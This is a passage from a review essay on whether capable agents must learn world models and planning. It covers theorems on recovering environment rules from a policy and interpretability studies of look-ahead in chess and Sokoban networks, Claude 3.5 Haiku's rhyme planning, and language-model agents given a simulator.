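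|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(k + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

where k is now the number of attempts. For the lever that works half the time, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives 0.044 instead of 0.075. The new bound has a floor, however. With the same failure rate it never falls below 0.031, however many attempts there are, and beyond about 250 attempts the older bound is tighter.

The certificate also requires the tester to know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. It can therefore show where an agent's implied model is right, for example in a simulator, but it can't reveal rules that nobody knows. In one demonstration, an agent planned routes through a maze of 625 cells using a map built from limited experience. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers put them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen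 and paper at uncertified ones.

Without a certificate that the agent is competent, a wrong model of its environment can fit its behaviour. Suppose a driver keeps heading for a bridge that is closed nine days out of ten. An observer who assumes the driver is competent will conclude that the bridge is usually open. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same policy does well on all of them. They conclude that observing a policy is "not sufficient" to identify the environment's rules.

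If an agent falls more than 50% short of the best possible agent on goals of depth 10 that the best agent always achieves, but at most 10% short in a model, the error they guarantee in that model is only about 0.02 on some transition. A more serious difficulty is that an observer may not know whether an agent is competent. The failure rate is measured relative to the best possible agent, and calculating how well that agent would do generally requires the probabilities that the observer wanted to recover. The observer can avoid this problem on some tests, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time can't be far from the best. But the most informative bets are close to even, so the best agent also loses about half of them.

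### Where the model is

A network computes its choices from its weights and inputs. If those choices reveal the rules of its environment, and the inputs don't supply the rules, then information about them must be in the weights. A thermostat couldn't pass these tests because it has nowhere to store 2,000 probabilities.

Being able to recover the rules from an agent's choices doesn't imply that the agent stores them in a form it could use to make predictions. We can work out from a well-designed bus timetable how fast traffic moves on each road at each hour, but the timetable doesn't list any speeds, and passengers can use it without knowing them. Similarly, the observer in these theorems calculates a model from the agent's choices, and the agent need not do that calculation itself.

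An agent that stores a world model doesn't necessarily plan with it. For each of the 2,000 probabilities in the small environment, a machine could store the value of k at which it should switch sides. With 50 attempts, each value takes about 6 bits, so the list would fit in 1.5 kilobytes. To answer a bet, the machine would look up the right value, make its first move accordingly and then move at random. It would be optimal on every goal that the original proof uses. Its list is a world model of sorts, since dividing each value by 50 gives an estimate of a probability. But the machine never predicts where an action will lead or compares two courses of action.

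This machine would fail at many other goals, such as reaching a particular state at the next step, and the theorem as stated requires competence at all goals up to a certain depth. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no practical machine could store a separate answer for each. It is plausible that an agent of reasonable size would have to plan to cope with them all, but the proof doesn't show this. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

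None of these theorems shows that the system has a world model and a search process as separate parts, as Wentworth required, and none fully covers the settings he had in mind. The original theorem and the one about a single reward assume that the environment is finite and that the agent sees all of it. The extension to hidden states removes the second assumption but relies on goals that an agent can achieve by wandering blindly. Nayebi's work comes closest because it allows hidden states and proves something about memory, but it still assumes a finite number of hidden states and allows the memory to have any form.

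More generally, theorems of this kind can't establish planning because none of them limits the agent's size or running time. They therefore apply to an enormous lookup table, which doesn't plan. To show that capable agents must plan, a theorem would need a condition that excludes the table, such as the cap on length in Altair's scheme.

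## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

An agent's choices alone don't show whether it plans, so researchers have to look inside the network. They have done this mostly with networks that play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban. In both games, short-sighted moves tend to lead to failure, and ordinary programs can compute the right answers for comparison.

### Three kinds of test

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by the result. The predictions don't have to come from a separate world model.

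One test for planning in a game-playing network is to look for future moves in its internal activity. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as where a piece will go two moves later. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information. But the probe may have computed part of the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. Even if the activations do contain the information, the network may not use it.

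Another test is to change the network's activations. If overwriting the activity that represents a later left turn makes the agent take a different route, the agent was using that information. However, this doesn't show where the information came from. A driver who has memorised a route also has its future turns stored in memory, and altering that memory would change the route he drives. To rule out memorisation, researchers need to see the plan form, for example by observing it change when the agent finds a road blocked.

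Researchers can also test for planning by giving the network extra computing steps before it has to act. The extra steps would help an unfinished search but not a lookup table. However, a network might improve because it used the steps to work out what is on the board, and a planner that has already finished won't improve.

### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without a program that searches through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion. To choose a move, they ran the network once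 for each legal move and picked the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a level its makers called grandmaster, but only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that this label goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings run well above those from games over a board, and nobody had tested such networks at slow time controls. The network was certainly strong, though, as it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have memorised the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

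Search contributed to the network's play even though the network had no search program. Stockfish searched when it produced the training data, so some of the planning happened earlier, as it did for the driver who follows a card. The network may also search internally. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so a deep network could follow a line of play for several moves. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5% and 81.3% of a smaller set of puzzles. The overall increase is consistent with internal search, but it wasn't steady, and extra layers also help with tasks that involve no search.

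The program that played online used Stockfish to choose its move in some easily won positions, where the network gave several moves almost the same score and sometimes switched between different ways of winning. If the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning, the program played Stockfish's top choice. The network's training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, however many moves it took, so the network was not trained to rank a quick win above a slow one. Its switching therefore does not necessarily mean that it had no plan.

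Unfamiliar positions are a harder test of whether a network has learned more than common patterns. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another network of the same size. It kept choosing legal moves in positions very different from those in its training data. In Chess960, where the pieces start in random places, it adapted to some extent but played worse than programs that search explicitly. This result doesn't show whether the network planned badly or didn't plan at all.

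### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the activations of a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally uses the network to guide a search, and the network was trained to predict the moves that such a search would favour. The researchers studied the network without the search. Each of the network's 15 layers has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for signs of a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

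The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original board. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the follow-up move lands, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct *first* move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%.

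They also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could identify the follow-up move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a random network.

These results show that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play.

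In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the square of one line's follow-up move often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it were weighing one against the other. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Surprisingly, disturbing the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect, even though a chess plan has to account for those replies. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same thing and suggested that the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious. Cruz concluded that the network might be planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

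A newer Leela network seems to evaluate different moves side by side. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, listed the 100 internal features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared on both lists, and less than 2% did when the network strongly favoured one move.

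However, the network's look-ahead is unreliable. In one position the researchers tested, the queen could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of the player's own pawns, which was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. A program that searched just one move ahead would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

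Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, offer an explanation for some of these mistakes. They took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final layer didn't. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and the solved ones, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and the correct move was often a sacrifice.

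When the researchers changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the network with the same change solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change therefore did more than recover lost solutions, and some of the gain may have come from generally more aggressive play, which tends to work in puzzles.

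Further training can correct some of these mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong Leela network by having it play against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles had risen from 77% to 81%. In most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the correct move second or third. The trained network still failed every puzzle it had previously missed where the original had given the correct move a probability below about 5%. Training therefore seems to have changed how the network ranked moves it had already identified, rather than how far ahead it looked.

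### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied a "model-free" network, meaning that its designers didn't build in a world model or a search program, and it learned from rewards alone. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next.

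The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced an obvious route that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. The researchers also tested copies of the network saved at different points in training. The extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the stage when these plans appeared.

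To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the activations in the last layer to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. The agent then took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% after random changes of the same size. When they did the same for the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

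In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar network builds its plans. The network stores these plans in grids of activations, each representing movement in one or more directions. Connections between the grids extend a path one square at a time and encode where each push will leave a box. If a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the connections that extend paths by 40% let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

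This is the best evidence that training can produce a planner nobody designed. The network isn't just recalling memorised routes, because it builds and revises routes on levels it hasn't seen, and the researchers identified the connections that do this. But the network doesn't have the separate parts that Wentworth requires. The connections that encode the effect of a push also extend the plan, so an engineer couldn't replace the planner and keep the world model. The design also makes this kind of search easier to learn, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the network runs several times per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

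Keeping activations between moves also lets a network spread its planning over time. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) compared Sokoban networks that kept their activations with networks that reset them at every move, using about the same amount of computation for both. With the smallest budget, the best network that kept its activations had four layers and did much better than the best one that reset them, which had eight. Among networks that kept their activations, one with two layers began with less complete plans than one with four, but caught up within a few moves and solved the puzzles about as well.

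### Language models and agents

Language models are harder to test because they have no short list of legal moves and often no single correct answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" had appeared before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

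The model therefore selected an endpoint and then produced words that led to it, which is a simple form of planning. But it planned only one line ahead, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model predicts the effects of actions in an environment over many steps. The model is also several generations old.

Many agents now combine a language model with external tools, which could include a world model. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator in which the agents could try out actions before taking them. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, all since superseded, on tasks that included Sokoban, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment for these tasks, so its predictions were accurate.

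With the simulator available, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in only 21% of tasks. Making the models use it lowered average success further. The agents often simulated the same thing repeatedly without making progress, or used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. The agents that called it the most did worst, although harder tasks may have led to both more calls and more failures.

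An accurate world model is therefore not enough, because an agent must also decide which actions to simulate and how to use the results. But these failures don't show that the models had no internal planner, since a model that ignores an external simulator may still plan internally. The agents also aren't counterexamples to the claim that reliable steering implies internal planning, because they didn't steer reliably. Without the simulator, for instance, none of them solved more than 6% of the Sokoban puzzles.

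### What a counterexample would need

Unlike the language-model agents, the chess and Sokoban networks steer reliably, even from positions that were not in their training data. If one of them had no planner, the universal claim would be false for that game, but Kwa's version could still hold because it allows rare exceptions.

To establish a counterexample, researchers would need to fully explain the network's success and find no part that predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to choose an action. They don't yet have a complete explanation even for the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't say what 21 of its 96 grids of activations do.

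The positive results support the claim, but they come from a biased sample. Researchers chose chess and Sokoban because planning helps in these games, and Jenner and colleagues also picked the positions in which look-ahead was most likely. The results show that ordinary training can produce planning or something close to it, but not how often it does so in other tasks.

Failing to find a plan would be weaker evidence than finding one, because a plan is easy to miss. Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and their probes might have found nothing if it had stored the plan in another form. A network may also look ahead only in difficult positions or, like the two-layer Sokoban network, finish its plan several moves after a researcher has looked for it.

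Interventions can also miss information that a network uses, because the network may keep it in several places. In the position with the immediate checkmate, Lin and colleagues blocked three internal features from receiving the information that a bishop was supporting the queen. This lowered the probability of the winning move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger intervention on the same features lowered it to 0.7%. Someone who had tried only the weaker intervention might have concluded that the network hardly used this information.

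The weight of a negative result depends on how often the tests detect planning when it is there. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a network plans, and the tests never give false alarms. A negative result lowers that chance to about 9% if the tests detect 90% of networks that plan, but only to about 41% if they detect 30%. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by running the same tests on networks deliberately built to plan.
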